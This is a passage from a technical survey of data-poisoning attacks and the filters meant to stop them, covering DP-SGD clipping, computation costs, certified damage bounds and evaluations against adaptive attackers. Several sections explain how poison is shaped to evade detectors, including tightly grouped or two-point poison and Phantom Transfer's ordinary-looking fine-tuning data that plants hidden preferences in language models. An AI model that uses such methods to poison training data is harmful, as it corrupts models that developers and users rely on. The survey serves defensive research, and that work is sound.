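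1. It computes each example's gradient separately, and shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit, the clipping norm, to that limit.
2. It adds random noise to the gradients before updating the model's weights.

With a clipping norm of 4, for example, a poison gradient of length 40 shrinks to 4, while a clean gradient of length 2 stays the same. The poison gradient is then twice as long as the clean one instead of twenty times as long. The method doesn't require identifying which examples are poison. Hong and colleagues chose it because, in the attacks they analysed, poison gradients tended to be longer than clean ones and to point in different directions. They selected settings for resistance to poison, and some of these give no meaningful privacy.

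The method worked well against some attacks. In a two-class task with pictures of dresses and coats, the researchers added 40 images with randomly flipped labels for every 100 clean ones. An ordinary model lost 2.8% of its accuracy, compared with 1.1% for a model trained with clipping. Adding noise brought no further benefit.

They also tested a targeted attack that inserts a single poison example when the defender retrains an existing model. On shopping records, clipping reduced the attack's success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On clothing images, clipping brought the rate down to 1.3%, and the model lost 4% of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with noise gave about the same success rate on CIFAR-10 with a 15% loss of accuracy.

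Clipping limits each gradient but not their sum, so several poison examples can overcome it. On the shopping records, an attacker who could insert more examples still succeeded at least 94% of the time, though the average number needed rose from about 1 to 5. With enough noise, the success rate fell to 7% and the attacker needed 27.5 examples on average, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy.

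DP-SGD failed against the indiscriminate attack by Steinhardt and colleagues. With 40 poison examples for every 100 clean ones, an ordinary model lost 17.8% of its accuracy, and a model with a clipping norm of 2 lost 21.7%. Larger clipping norms didn't help either. The poison consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images, so their gradients all pointed in the same few directions. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic. A check for exact duplicates would catch it, so DP-SGD with even a simple filter could work better than DP-SGD alone.

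Hong and colleagues mark their method as adding no computation, but the running times above contradict this for neural networks. DP-SGD took 3.3 times as long as plain training on the photographs and 3.6 times as long on the digits. It is slower because it has to clip each gradient separately, while ordinary training only needs the sum of the gradients in each batch, which standard software computes efficiently. Li, Miller and colleagues first describe the method as needing little computation, because it requires no work before or after training, but later in the same paper they report that it greatly lengthens the training of ResNets.

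The results for accuracy were also mixed. On the photographs, DP-SGD reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 82.7% without an attack, and from 74.3% to 68.5% under the strongest attack. On the news posts, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 52.8% to 76.5%. It seems most useful for small models, where it also takes little computation.

A defender can save computation by training privately for only the original model or only the update. Hong and colleagues tested both options on the shopping records with the single-example attack. Using DP-SGD only for the update reduced the attack's success rate from 46.6% to 17.8%, and using it only for the original model reduced the rate to 16.7%. A defender who expects frequent updates could therefore train privately only once and still keep some protection, although these results come from one small linear model. When only the original model was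 trained with DP-SGD, an attacker allowed several examples still succeeded every time, but needed 3.5 of them on average instead of 1.8.

### Why the cost returns

Most of this computation recurs when a dataset keeps growing, because the defender has to score the new examples and may also have to refit the detector, rescore the old data and retrain the model.

For example, suppose a dataset starts empty and grows by m examples a week for 52 weeks. Scoring only the new examples takes 52m scorings over the year. Rescoring the whole dataset every week takes m scorings in the first week, 2m in the second, and so on up to 52m in the last. The total is m × 52 × 53/2 = 1,378m, which is 26.5 times as many. If the dataset started with N examples, rescoring everything would add another 52N scorings.

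Whether the difference matters depends on how the developer updates the model. Suppose scoring takes one forward pass and the developer retrains from scratch every week for 10 epochs. Training then takes as much computation as 30 forward passes per example, so rescoring everything adds only about 3% and is hardly worth avoiding. But if the developer trains the existing model once on the new examples, a year of training takes as much computation as 156m forward passes, and rescoring everything takes almost nine times as much.

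Storing results can reduce the work. If a public network provides the representations, they stay valid when new data arrive, so the defender only has to compute them for the new examples. Nearest-neighbour scores can also reuse earlier comparisons. Comparing every pair again each week takes about 24,000m² comparisons over the year, while comparing only the new examples with one another and with the old ones takes about 1,350m². The defender can use those same comparisons to update the old examples' scores. Scores based on the model's own loss or gradients are harder to reuse because they change whenever the model does.

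### What scoring only new data can miss

Skipping the old data is safest when the defender knows they are clean. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, distinguish two situations. In one, the original training set is clean and poison arrives later, through further data collection or online learning. The defender can then test the new data on clean validation examples, as RONI does. In the other, poison may have been present from the start, and no time stamp or other marker identifies a clean part. Scoring only new data is a poor choice then, because any poison in the old data goes undetected.

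A dataset that starts clean can accumulate poison gradually. An attacker who submits five poisoned documents a week will have submitted 250 after 50 weeks. A filter that looks for recurring phrases might miss five documents in a weekly batch but find 250 in the full dataset. To find them, the defender has to keep the old documents and search them again.

Removing some poison can also expose more, as when Sever needed an extra round to find the zero-gradient examples in the spam data. If removing this week's poison exposes poison that arrived a month ago, a defender who filters only this week's data will leave the older poison in place.

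Using previously accepted data as the reference for judging new data is also risky, because a few missed poison examples would become part of the reference. *SAGE* cites tests of slightly contaminated trusted sets, which suggest that this approach could fail quickly. A small, fixed set of examples checked by hand would be safer.

A reasonable compromise is to score new data every week and rescore everything once a quarter. In the example above, the four full scorings take 130m and the other 48 weeks take 48m, for a total of 178m. This is about an eighth of the computation needed to rescore everything every week. But poison that only a full rescoring can reveal may stay in the dataset for up to three months, and the model may learn from it in the meantime.

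### Rejecting examples as they arrive

Some models learn online, updating their weights as each new example or small batch arrives. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, propose a rejection rule for such models that adds almost no computation:

1. Give the new example to the current model.
2. Look up the probability that the model assigns to the class named on the label.
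3. If that probability is below a threshold β, skip the example and leave the weights unchanged.
4. Otherwise, train on it as usual.

With β = 0.1, for instance, the model skips an image labelled "9" if it gives that digit a probability of 4%, and learns from it if the probability is 15%. Training requires the forward pass anyway, so the rule adds only a comparison, and a rejected example needs no backward pass.

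Collinge and colleagues tested the rule on a simple classifier for all ten handwritten digits. During the attack, 10% of the incoming data was poison designed to make the model confuse 6s and 9s. Without a defence, the error between those two digits rose from 12% to 25%. With β = 0.1, the rule prevented the damage completely and didn't reduce performance when there was no attack. The attacker had not designed the poison to get past the rule, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

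The rule assumes that the model is already fairly accurate. A new model assigns low probabilities to many correct labels, so it could reject the examples that would improve it most. If the threshold β is too low, more poison gets through, and if it is too high, the model can't adapt to genuine changes. For example, when spammers or ordinary correspondents start writing in a new way, the old model may reject their correctly labeled messages. An online system usually discards data after using them, so the defender may be unable to correct a wrong rejection later.

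Collinge and colleagues also recommend a separate rejection mechanism for each class, since an attack on one class may barely affect the overall error. This would still add very little computation, because the model computes the probabilities of all classes in the same forward pass.

The second defence takes more computation but doesn't reject any data. It trains two copies of the classifier, one that learns quickly and one that learns slowly, and combines their predictions. The fast copy adapts to genuine changes, and the slow one is less affected by sudden attacks. A set of 200 clean validation images determines how much weight each copy gets. In a test with 17% poison, the fast copy's weight fell from 92% to 8% after the attack began, which protected the combined prediction. Running two copies roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and the validation images must be kept clean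 and up to date.

### Filtering data for a large language model

For large language models, scoring the data can be cheap compared with training because the scorer can be much smaller than the model. Training takes about 6 × P × D arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, a formula that *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) also uses. The forward pass accounts for a third of this, so a scorer with S parameters can read the same text in about 2 × S × D operations. The cost of scoring as a share of training is therefore

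(2 × S × D) / (6 × P × D) = S / (3P).

Scoring 10 trillion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter scorer takes 2 × 10²² operations. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁴, so scoring takes 1/210 as much computation, or about 0.5%.

Measured increases in computation are similar. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed hazardous material from pretraining data, and its most computationally demanding filter added less than 1% to the computation for training. A weaker version added 0.61%. To save computation, the filter first searched for blocked terms and passed only some documents to a trained classifier. *Deep Ignorance* didn't look for poisoned data, so its results show that filtering at this scale is computationally practical, but not that such a filter would find an attack.

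*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports how long it took to compute representations of large image datasets, again to select useful data and not to find poison. The computation took the equivalent of 24 hours on one graphics processor for LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, and 17 hours for DataComp. A developer can store the representations and reuse them in later experiments, so this preparation becomes a smaller share of the total computation as the developer does more training with the same data.

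The 0.5% figure can be too low because it assumes that the developer trains once on all the text the scorer processes. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the text and trains once on that, the scorer processes ten times as many tokens as the model, and the share rises to about 5%. Trying four scorers or running the filter four times quadruples the computation used for filtering. Even a small percentage can be a large amount of computation. Scoring 10 trillion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model takes about two thirds as much computation as the entire training run in *Deep Ignorance*, judging by the percentages the paper reports.

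Gradient scores take more computation because they require a backward pass. With a 1-billion-parameter scorer, scoring rises from about 0.5% to 1.4% of the training computation. If the defender computes the gradients with the 70-billion-parameter model itself, one round of scoring takes as much computation as training on the whole dataset once. Large language models are often trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so this could nearly double the total. The defender also needs a trained model to start with. Methods such as Sever are therefore much more practical for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

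*DAiSy*, which selects useful text while a language model trains, shows how much more computation it can take to use gradients than stored representations. Scoring a candidate from its stored representation takes one multiplication of two lists of 769 numbers, which is negligible. Comparing the gradients from the training text with the gradient for a target task takes 19.9% as much arithmetic as a training step.

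Filtering also takes time that a count of arithmetic operations leaves out. DAiSy, for example, has to read its stored representations from disk. *Let Training Guide Selection* measured a filter that runs during training and found that most of its overhead came from moving data in memory and waiting for different parts of the computation to finish. To find out whether filtering will delay a training run, a developer should therefore time it on a sample with the actual hardware, and include the time to load the data.

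## Testing the filter against an attacker who knows it

A filter that stops existing attacks may fail against an attacker who designs the poisoned data to get past it. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the number of possible attacks is practically unlimited, so testing a filter on known attacks can't show that it will stop a new one.

Koh and colleagues found that their five filters stopped every earlier attack they tried. They then designed new attacks with the filters in mind, and these got past them. On the Enron spam data, when the defender filtered by loss, an earlier attack raised the error to 10.0%, while a version that took this filter into account raised it to 23.7%. A developer who tested only the earlier attack would have badly overestimated the filter.

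*TraceGuard* describes a recurring pattern in which a defence treats some property as a sign of poison, and later attackers find ways to reduce that property while keeping most of the harmful effect.

### What a fair test specifies

A fair test states what the attacker is assumed to know. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the filter, the training algorithm and all the clean training data. Assuming this much knowledge is reasonable because security that relies on secrecy fails once the secret gets out, and a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates. Koh and colleagues also let the attacker see the test set. A defender can then repeat the test, removing one piece of the attacker's knowledge at a time, to see which pieces the attack needs.

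The test should also cover several poison fractions, including zero, because a filter that works at 3% may collapse at 20%.

Koh and colleagues run five filters separately on the same poisoned data and judge the attack by the filter that limits the damage most, so an attack counts as successful only if it beats all five. A developer who wants to evaluate one filter needs to test it against many attacks, each adjusted to that filter, and judge it by the attack that does the most damage.

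The test should measure the model's error with and without poison, both before and after filtering. Suppose a spam filter has an error of 3% on clean data, 30% with poison and 24% after the defender removes outliers. The defence has cut the error by six percentage points, but the error is still eight times its level on clean data.

### An upper bound on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown attacks by calculating a limit on the damage that any attack can do. They treat a filter as a region of allowed examples, so any poison that survives the filter must lie inside that region.

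1. Pick any fixed model θ. Let L(θ) be its average loss on the clean data, and M(θ) the highest loss it has on any example the filter would allow.
2. If the attacker adds ε poison examples per clean example, the total loss of θ, divided by the number of clean examples, is at most L(θ) + ε·M(θ).
3. Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total can't be higher than that of θ.
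4. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed its total loss.

The average clean loss of the trained model is therefore at most L(θ) + ε·M(θ), whatever the poison. For example, if L(θ) is 0.03, M(θ) is 0.2 and ε is 0.3, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Every choice of θ gives a valid limit, so the researchers search for the θ that gives the smallest one. The same search produces a specific attack, and the worst possible damage lies between the damage from that attack and the limit.

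The limit applies to ordinary test inputs only if the training set is large enough to represent them and the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter to the model. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. The defender needs clean data to compute the limit, so they can use it to choose a filter in advance, with a clean dataset similar to the one the filter will screen. They can't use it to certify that a suspect dataset is safe.

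The calculation is most reliable for a filter that the attacker can't influence. Steinhardt and colleagues applied it to a combination of the centroid and slab filters, using the true class centroids. This gave the 7% limit on the error for handwritten 1s and 7s, with 30 poison examples per 100 clean ones, and a 10% limit for photographs of dogs and fish. No attack they tried raised the error above 4% on either task.

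With centroids estimated from the poisoned data, the error reached 22% on the photographs and, as already described, 40% on the digits. The poison had changed the direction of the line between the centroids, so the slab filter was measuring distances along the wrong line. The centroid filter alone was too weak to make up for this. A developer who tests a filter fitted to clean data, then deploys one fitted to untrusted data, may therefore have a much weaker defence than the one they tested.

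Even a filter that uses the true centroids doesn't protect every dataset. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative, adding 3 poison examples per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23% despite this filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's 89,527 word features, many of which are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. The irrelevant words enlarge the region the filter allows without moving the two classes further apart.

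*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) tested this explanation on several datasets. It divided the distance between the classes by the spread within them, and also by the size of the region open to the attacker. Both ratios correlated closely with the damage from the best attacks. The second ratio was 0.24 for one of the robust datasets and 0.01 for one of the highly vulnerable ones. The Adult dataset resisted poisoning despite a high error on clean data, so a high error doesn't by itself imply vulnerability. The evidence that these ratios cause the differences is still preliminary, but a defender with a linear model could calculate them on similar clean data before relying on a filter.

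### Five filters against 3% poison

Koh and colleagues tested filters based on the centroid, slab, nearest-neighbour, subspace and loss scores. Each filter removed 5% of each class, and the attacker added 3 poison examples for every 100 clean ones. The table shows the highest error their attacks achieved in each case against the filter that limited the damage most.

| Task | Features | Error without poison | Error with poison, after filtering |
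|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 5,116 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

Each filter removed more examples than the attacker had added, but on the two text datasets most of the removed examples were clean. Even 1% poison raised the error on Enron to 13%. The digit results are consistent with the earlier limit, which showed that the digit data is safe when there is little poison.

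The centroid filter was essential, because without any limit on distance an attacker could change the model almost arbitrarily. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on every dataset tested, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. The attacks would have been just as effective without the nearest-neighbour and subspace filters.

### Why coordinated poison can look normal

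A detector scores each example by comparing it with the rest of the dataset, part of which the attacker controls. Similar poison examples are close neighbours of one another, so their nearest-neighbour scores can look normal, as the copies' scores did in the earlier example with points on a line. A group of poison examples can also pull the fitted subspace towards itself. The loss score fails too, because fitting a group of similar examples reduces the total training loss more than fitting a single odd one, so the group's losses fall during training.

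An attacker who groups poisoned points tightly to evade the filter may not have to accept less damage. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common types of two-class linear model, tightly grouped poison can be as harmful as poison spread across the allowed region. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because near-copies have much the same effect.

The centroid and slab scores are harder to evade this way, because a small group can't move a class average far. But they are still calculated for each example separately, and a set of individually ordinary examples can have an unusual combined effect. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve over 1,000 clean examples, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 1 in 20 of them lies at least 2 away from the average, so 30 poison examples at 2 wouldn't stand out. Adding 30 more clean examples would typically move the average by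 about 0.005, because the high and low values mostly cancel. The 30 poison examples move it by 0.058, about eleven times as much, because they all lie on the same side. This shift is small, but a spam classifier combines thousands of features, and small shifts in many of them can add up.

Koh and colleagues doubt that a better outlier detector would be enough. Even if the detector had a perfect description of the clean data, an attacker could still submit realistic examples in unrealistic proportions.

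Koh and colleagues see more promise in changing the training method. If the defender could train by directly minimizing the number of mistakes, poison making up a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training set, which is 3.1 percentage points for a share of 3%. With the hinge loss, the increase on Enron was about 21 points, because that loss has no maximum and a few badly fitted examples can outweigh many clean ones. But minimizing mistakes directly is computationally hard in general, and a loss with a maximum could create new openings for an attacker. They therefore favour methods with proven guarantees, such as Sever.

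### Filters that made regression worse

Sever and TRIM did poorly in a more recent test, even though the attacker had no information about the filter. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker the training data and the type of model. The attacker could accept less damage in return for a lower risk of detection. The researchers tested TRIM, Sever and Huber regression on data about loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use.

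Each defence's gain was measured as the percentage by which it reduced the error compared with using no defence. For example, if the error was 0.20 without a filter and 0.25 with one, the gain would be −25%, and the defender would have done better not to filter the data.

Against the most aggressive poison, the defences generally helped when poison made up less than about 15% of the data, but several made the model worse at higher levels. Against the stealthiest poison, most defences made the model worse than no defence at all. The stealthiest poison did less damage to an undefended model than the most aggressive one, so the attacker gave up some damage in exchange for concealment.

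A filter can do harm because it has to remove something. If the poison fits the model about as well as the clean data does, a filter that removes badly fitted examples throws away clean ones. In one artificial example, TRIM rejected several clean points and none of the poison. In another, it began to miss poison when the poison's share reached about 24%, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of poison points. By then the poison had shifted the model so much that clean points could have larger errors than poisoned ones. On the loan data, the defences performed even worse with neural networks than with linear regression.

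Such large shares of poison are unrealistic for most web data, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider industrial sensors. Many of these sensors come from the same few suppliers, so an attacker who finds one weakness may be able to take over a large share of them.

The researchers also propose their own filter, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain each prediction is and rejects values too far outside the expected range. It needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of the poison fraction. It was competitive with the other defences when poison was scarce and did better than most of them when poison exceeded 20% to 30%. DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted data, also did well except on house prices. The attacker had not adapted to BayesClean, so the filter may do worse against someone who knows how it works.

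### Phantom Transfer and the informed defender

*Phantom Transfer* gives the defender the advantage in information. Its attack poisons a language model's fine-tuning data with short, ordinary-looking answers that make the model favour Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers compared a basic defender, who expects poisoning but doesn't know the method or the target, with a fully informed one, who knows both.

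Two of the filters had a different version for each defender. The word-frequency filter flags examples containing words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset, which for the informed defender was a clean version of the dataset under attack. The other filter is a language model that judges the examples. The basic judge looks for suspicious themes, while the informed judge is given a description of the attack, its target and some examples.

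| Filter | *Phantom Transfer* poison flagged | Clean examples flagged | Poison flagged in other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3% to 5.4% | not given | 100% in one attack, 0% in another |
| Language-model judge, basic | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% | 100% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 1.4% to 5.8% | not given | 100% in four attacks |

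The basic judge flagged a smaller share of the poison than of clean data, so it was useless here. The same filters had caught all the poison in a conventional backdoor dataset with an obvious trigger word, and the informed judge had also caught several subtler attacks. A developer could easily have concluded from those tests that the filters were reliable.

Filtering did little to stop the attack. When asked for a favourite in the relevant category, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers after the control, which removed 10% of the training examples at random, and in 64% after the informed judge had filtered the data. Having another language model rewrite every answer in the training data reduced the rate to 60%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting reduced the Reagan rate from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

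The researchers also tried activation clustering, spectral signatures and two other detectors that look for unusual representations. None of them stopped the attack on GPT-4.1 mini. A classifier trained on known poison for the same four targets reduced the Stalin rate to zero, but the rates for the other three targets stayed between 34% and 56%. A real defender also wouldn't have such training data.

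Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so these results are weaker evidence against outlier detection than they appear. A detector that searches for an unusual minority can't work without a clean majority for comparison. This doesn't explain the informed judge's poor results, because that judge had information about what to look for.

The attack's success also depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. In a separate test, 2,000 poison examples among 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 among 10,000, both 40%. This differs from the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, where the number of poison examples mattered far more than the percentage. An attacker would need to control a large share of the fine-tuning data, which seems most plausible when one supplier delivers the whole dataset. A developer who gets data from several suppliers and records where each example came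 from would be much harder to attack this way.

### A small amount of poison in fine-tuning data

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested filters on a more typical mixture of 100 poison examples and 5,040 clean ones. The poison makes a model more likely to reveal questions that other users contributed to its training data. The attacker doesn't know which model the developer will train, and the paper doesn't describe adjusting the poison to any filter. The poison examples look like normal questions and answers about mathematics.

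The researchers tested three text anomaly detectors: CVDD, which learns what normal text looks like; DATE, which trains a network on artificial tasks to recognize unusual text; and SIK, which looks for isolated examples in a representation space. They ran each on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together, for nine configurations in total. They removed duplicates first, then set every threshold to flag 2% of the remaining examples, close to the true poison fraction.

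Five of the nine configurations caught no poison. The best one, CVDD applied to responses, caught 38.8% of it, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poison. CVDD on the full pairs caught 14.3%. A language-model judge caught 4.1%, but only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poison. Since poison made up 1.9% of the data, picking examples at random would have been about as precise.

Even the best filter would probably leave enough poison for the attack to work. Removing 38.8% of 100 poison examples leaves about 61. In another experiment on the same mathematics data, 50 poison examples were enough to let an attacker extract 8.8% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. The paper doesn't report retraining on the filtered data, so the filter's actual effect is unknown.

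### What defenders can reply

Defenders can object that the attackers in the strictest tests know far more than real ones would, and some results support this objection. In Koh and colleagues' tests, the loss filter significantly reduced the damage when the attacker expected the hinge loss but the defender used a different one, and when the defender made only one pass through the data instead of training to the optimum. The other four filters didn't benefit from either change.

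*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) reports similar evidence from outside training. It tested a filter for documents that a language model looks up when answering a question. Attackers who knew the filter succeeded up to 35% of the time, still less often than without it. They also needed about 1,000 times the usual computing time, access to the inside of the model and the exact text of the honest documents. These requirements may deter most attackers, even if an expert can beat the filter.

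The attacker's knowledge of the filter doesn't explain all the failures. In the regression tests the attacker didn't know the filter, and nothing in the mathematics data suggests that the attacker tried to avoid one. Poison can also get past a detector because the detector measures the wrong property.

A second reply is that many attacks are simple, and filters still catch those. The filter in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* removed almost all the poison in most tests, whether the trigger was a clap, a whistle, a bark or music. The position and length of the sound made no difference. When the researchers assumed that the attacker had poisoned only one class, the filter usually removed less than 0.5% of the clean data. Filtering out such attacks is worthwhile if it removes little clean data and the developer doesn't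 treat the result as proof of safety.

Human reviewers can also miss poison. *SAGE* reports a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poison that changed an example's features but not its label, which is close to chance. Some poison that satisfies a statistical rule can still look strange to a person. Koh and colleagues note, for example, that their poisoned word counts might not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

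*Phantom Transfer* recommends combining records of where data came from, checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model. In its tests, questioning the models directly detected a problem in every evaluation of the ordinary attack, but also gave false alarms in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

A second defense helps only if it catches poison that the first one misses. If two defenses each miss 10% of poison independently, only 1% gets past both. Koh and colleagues' attacks got past five filters with one set of poison, so adding another outlier score may help little. Limiting how much data any one contributor can supply would be a better complement, because it doesn't depend on the poison looking unusual.

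## Why outlier-tolerant methods were tested mostly on two classes

The strictest tests of filters against attacks mostly used two-class tasks, such as telling spam from legitimate mail, a 1 from a 7, or a dog from a fish. Most robust learning methods were also tested mainly on two classes. A developer with ten classes can therefore find many published results for these methods but little evidence that applies directly.

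### What the original experiments covered

The table shows the tasks researchers used when they introduced or first analysed the main methods for protecting overall accuracy.

| Method | Tasks | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| RONI | Spam filtering | 2 |
| Centroid and slab filters, studied by Steinhardt and colleagues | Digits 1 and 7, dogs and fish, Enron spam, film reviews | 2 |
| Five filters, studied by Koh and colleagues | The same four tasks, plus one test on all ten digits | 2, and once 10 |
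| Filters with a trusted sample | Spam, digits 1 and 7 | 2 |
| Label correction | Breast cancer, digits, spam | 2 |
| TRIM | Warfarin doses, loan interest rates, house prices | None (regression) |
| Sever with linear regression | Artificial data, drug design | None (regression) |
| Sever with a support vector machine | Artificial data, Enron spam | 2 |
| Robust logistic regression | Proof only, alongside Sever | 2 |

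A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, and logistic regression is a close relative with a smoother loss.

The TRIM results don't directly support any claim about classification, because *Manipulating Machine Learning* covers only four versions of linear regression, which differ in how they penalize large weights. The paper calls regression "substantially different from classification", but points out that a developer can convert the predicted numbers into class labels. This is easy with two classes, for instance by calling an email spam if the number is above 0.5. With three classes such as cat, dog and ship, a single scale would have to put one of them between the other two, even though they have no natural order.

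The ten-digit test is the only one in the table with more than two classes. Koh and colleagues added 3% poison to the full digit collection, which raised the error from 7.5% without poison to 15.2% with the centroid filter and 13.7% with the loss filter. They reported no ten-class results for the other three filters.

### Backdoor filters had many classes from the start

Backdoor filters for neural networks are an exception, because they were tested on more than two classes. Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on handwritten digits and several kinds of road sign. The attacks followed the same pattern. Hong and colleagues list four targeted attacks, three on deep neural networks in multiclass tasks and an early one on a simple two-class model.

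Backdoor research usually used more than two classes, probably because a backdoor needs a model flexible enough to learn the trigger without changing its other answers. That model was usually a neural network for images, and the standard image datasets have ten classes or more. Two-class tests therefore appear mainly in research on indiscriminate attacks and linear models.

### Security tasks often have two answers

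According to *Manipulating Machine Learning*, by 2018 researchers had demonstrated poisoning in systems that detect worms, denial-of-service attacks and malicious PDF files, and in spam filters, digit recognition and sentiment analysis. Most of these systems classify inputs as harmful or harmless. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues describe this two-way choice as the typical form of a security task, and as common where a system has to identify threats quickly.

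These applications may have led researchers to test on two classes. That is a natural inference for RONI, which Nelson and colleagues built for a spam filter, but it can't explain the tests on digits, where researchers deliberately took two classes from a collection of ten.

### The attacks worked on two-class linear models

A second reason is that earlier indiscriminate attacks had worked against linear models on two-class tasks. Hong and colleagues give this reason for testing such attacks on pictures of dresses and coats, two of the ten kinds of clothing in their collection. They list seven earlier attacks, by Barreno, Biggio, Zhao, Steinhardt, Muñoz-González, Jagielski, Ma and their colleagues.

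| Attack | Model attacked | Task, according to Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Bayesian classifier | Two-class |
| Biggio and colleagues | Support vector machine | Two-class |
| Zhao and colleagues | Support vector machine | Two-class and multiclass |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Support vector machine | Two-class |
| Muñoz-González and colleagues | "LR" | Two-class and multiclass |
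| *Manipulating Machine Learning* | "LR" | Two-class |
| Ma and colleagues | Linear model | Two-class |

The entry for *Manipulating Machine Learning* is wrong because that paper attacks regression. Hong and colleagues use "LR" for linear regression in some places and logistic regression in others, which may have caused the mistake. The corrected count is six attacks on classifiers. All six used two-class tasks, and two also used tasks with more classes.

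It makes sense to test a defence where attacks succeed, because any defence looks perfect against an attack that does no damage. Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked neural networks, but according to Hong and colleagues, accuracy fell by less than 1%, so a filter tested against that attack would have had almost nothing to prevent. But a shortage of strong multiclass attacks then leads to a shortage of multiclass tests, and neither shortage shows that multiclass models are safe.

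Linear models are also much more accurate on a well-chosen pair of classes. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the error without poison was 0.7% for 1s and 7s, compared with 7.5% for all ten digits. Hong and colleagues left logistic regression out of their ten-class image experiments because its accuracy was below 50%. The damage from poison is hard to measure in a model that is already wrong most of the time. This probably encouraged two-class tests too, although neither group gives it as a reason.

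Later researchers reused the first tasks. Steinhardt and colleagues took the digits 1 and 7 from Biggio and colleagues, and the photographs of dogs and fish from Koh and Liang. Koh and colleagues then used the same four datasets as Steinhardt and colleagues. Diakonikolas and colleagues used the Enron emails and generated their poison with Koh and colleagues' attack. Reusing datasets makes results easier to compare, but the evidence in several papers therefore comes from the same few pairs of classes.

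### One boundary and one margin

Koh and colleagues give simplicity as their reason for choosing two classes. They don't explain what it simplified, but the formulas suggest an answer.

With two classes, a linear classifier needs only one list of weights, θ, and its boundary is the flat surface where the total θ · x is 0. For an example with features x and a label y of +1 or −1, the margin is

m = y(θ · x),

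and the hinge loss introduced earlier becomes

max(0, 1 − m).

The margin is positive when the classifier is right. Suppose an email has a total of 3. If its label is "spam", its margin is 3 and its loss is 0. If its label is "legitimate", its margin is −3 and its loss is 4. Changing the label only changes the margin's sign, so one formula covers both classes. Logistic regression instead uses the loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, which gives losses of 0.05 and 3.05 for the same email.

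This makes it easy to find the most harmful example that a filter allows. The loss is highest where the margin is lowest, so Steinhardt and colleagues search once among the allowed examples labelled +1 and once among those labelled −1, and keep the result with the higher loss. A multiclass model usually has a separate list of weights for each class, and it can assign a misclassified example to any of the other classes. With ten classes there are 10 × 9 = 90 combinations of label and wrong class to search, though each search is still simple.

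### Two points are enough for an attack

The two-class formulas also let an attacker replace different poison examples that share a label with copies of a single example. When an example's margin is below 1, the gradient of its hinge loss is −yx. Suppose two poison examples labelled "spam" (y = 1) have features (2, 0) and (0, 4), and both have margins below 1. Their gradients add up to (−2, −4). Two copies of their average, (1, 2), give the same total, so training ends at the same weights. The average also passes the filter if the region the filter allows for spam is convex, so that it contains the average of any two of its points.

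Koh and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to prove that an attacker can replace any set of poisoned examples with copies of two examples, one per class. The proof covers two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, and assumes that the replacement doesn't change the region the filter allows. This result made their attacks much easier to compute. With 3% poison in the Enron data, they had to optimize 2 examples instead of about 124.

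For a support vector machine with k classes, Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker needs at most k(k − 1) different poisoned examples, which is 90 for ten classes. (They describe this many as necessary in their main text, but they prove only that no more are needed.) The attacker must also decide how many copies of each to use. With two classes, this is a single ratio, and Koh and colleagues tried seven values of it for one of their attacks. With 90 examples, there are 2⁹⁰ ways, or about 10²⁷, just to choose which ones to use.

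Two of the three attacks by Koh and colleagues use this search, which they acknowledge quickly becomes infeasible with more classes. The third avoids it by choosing a label for each poison example as it goes along, and is the one they ran on all ten digits. So at least some of the evidence is limited to two classes because the attacks could not practically handle more.

### Guarantees for a single separating plane

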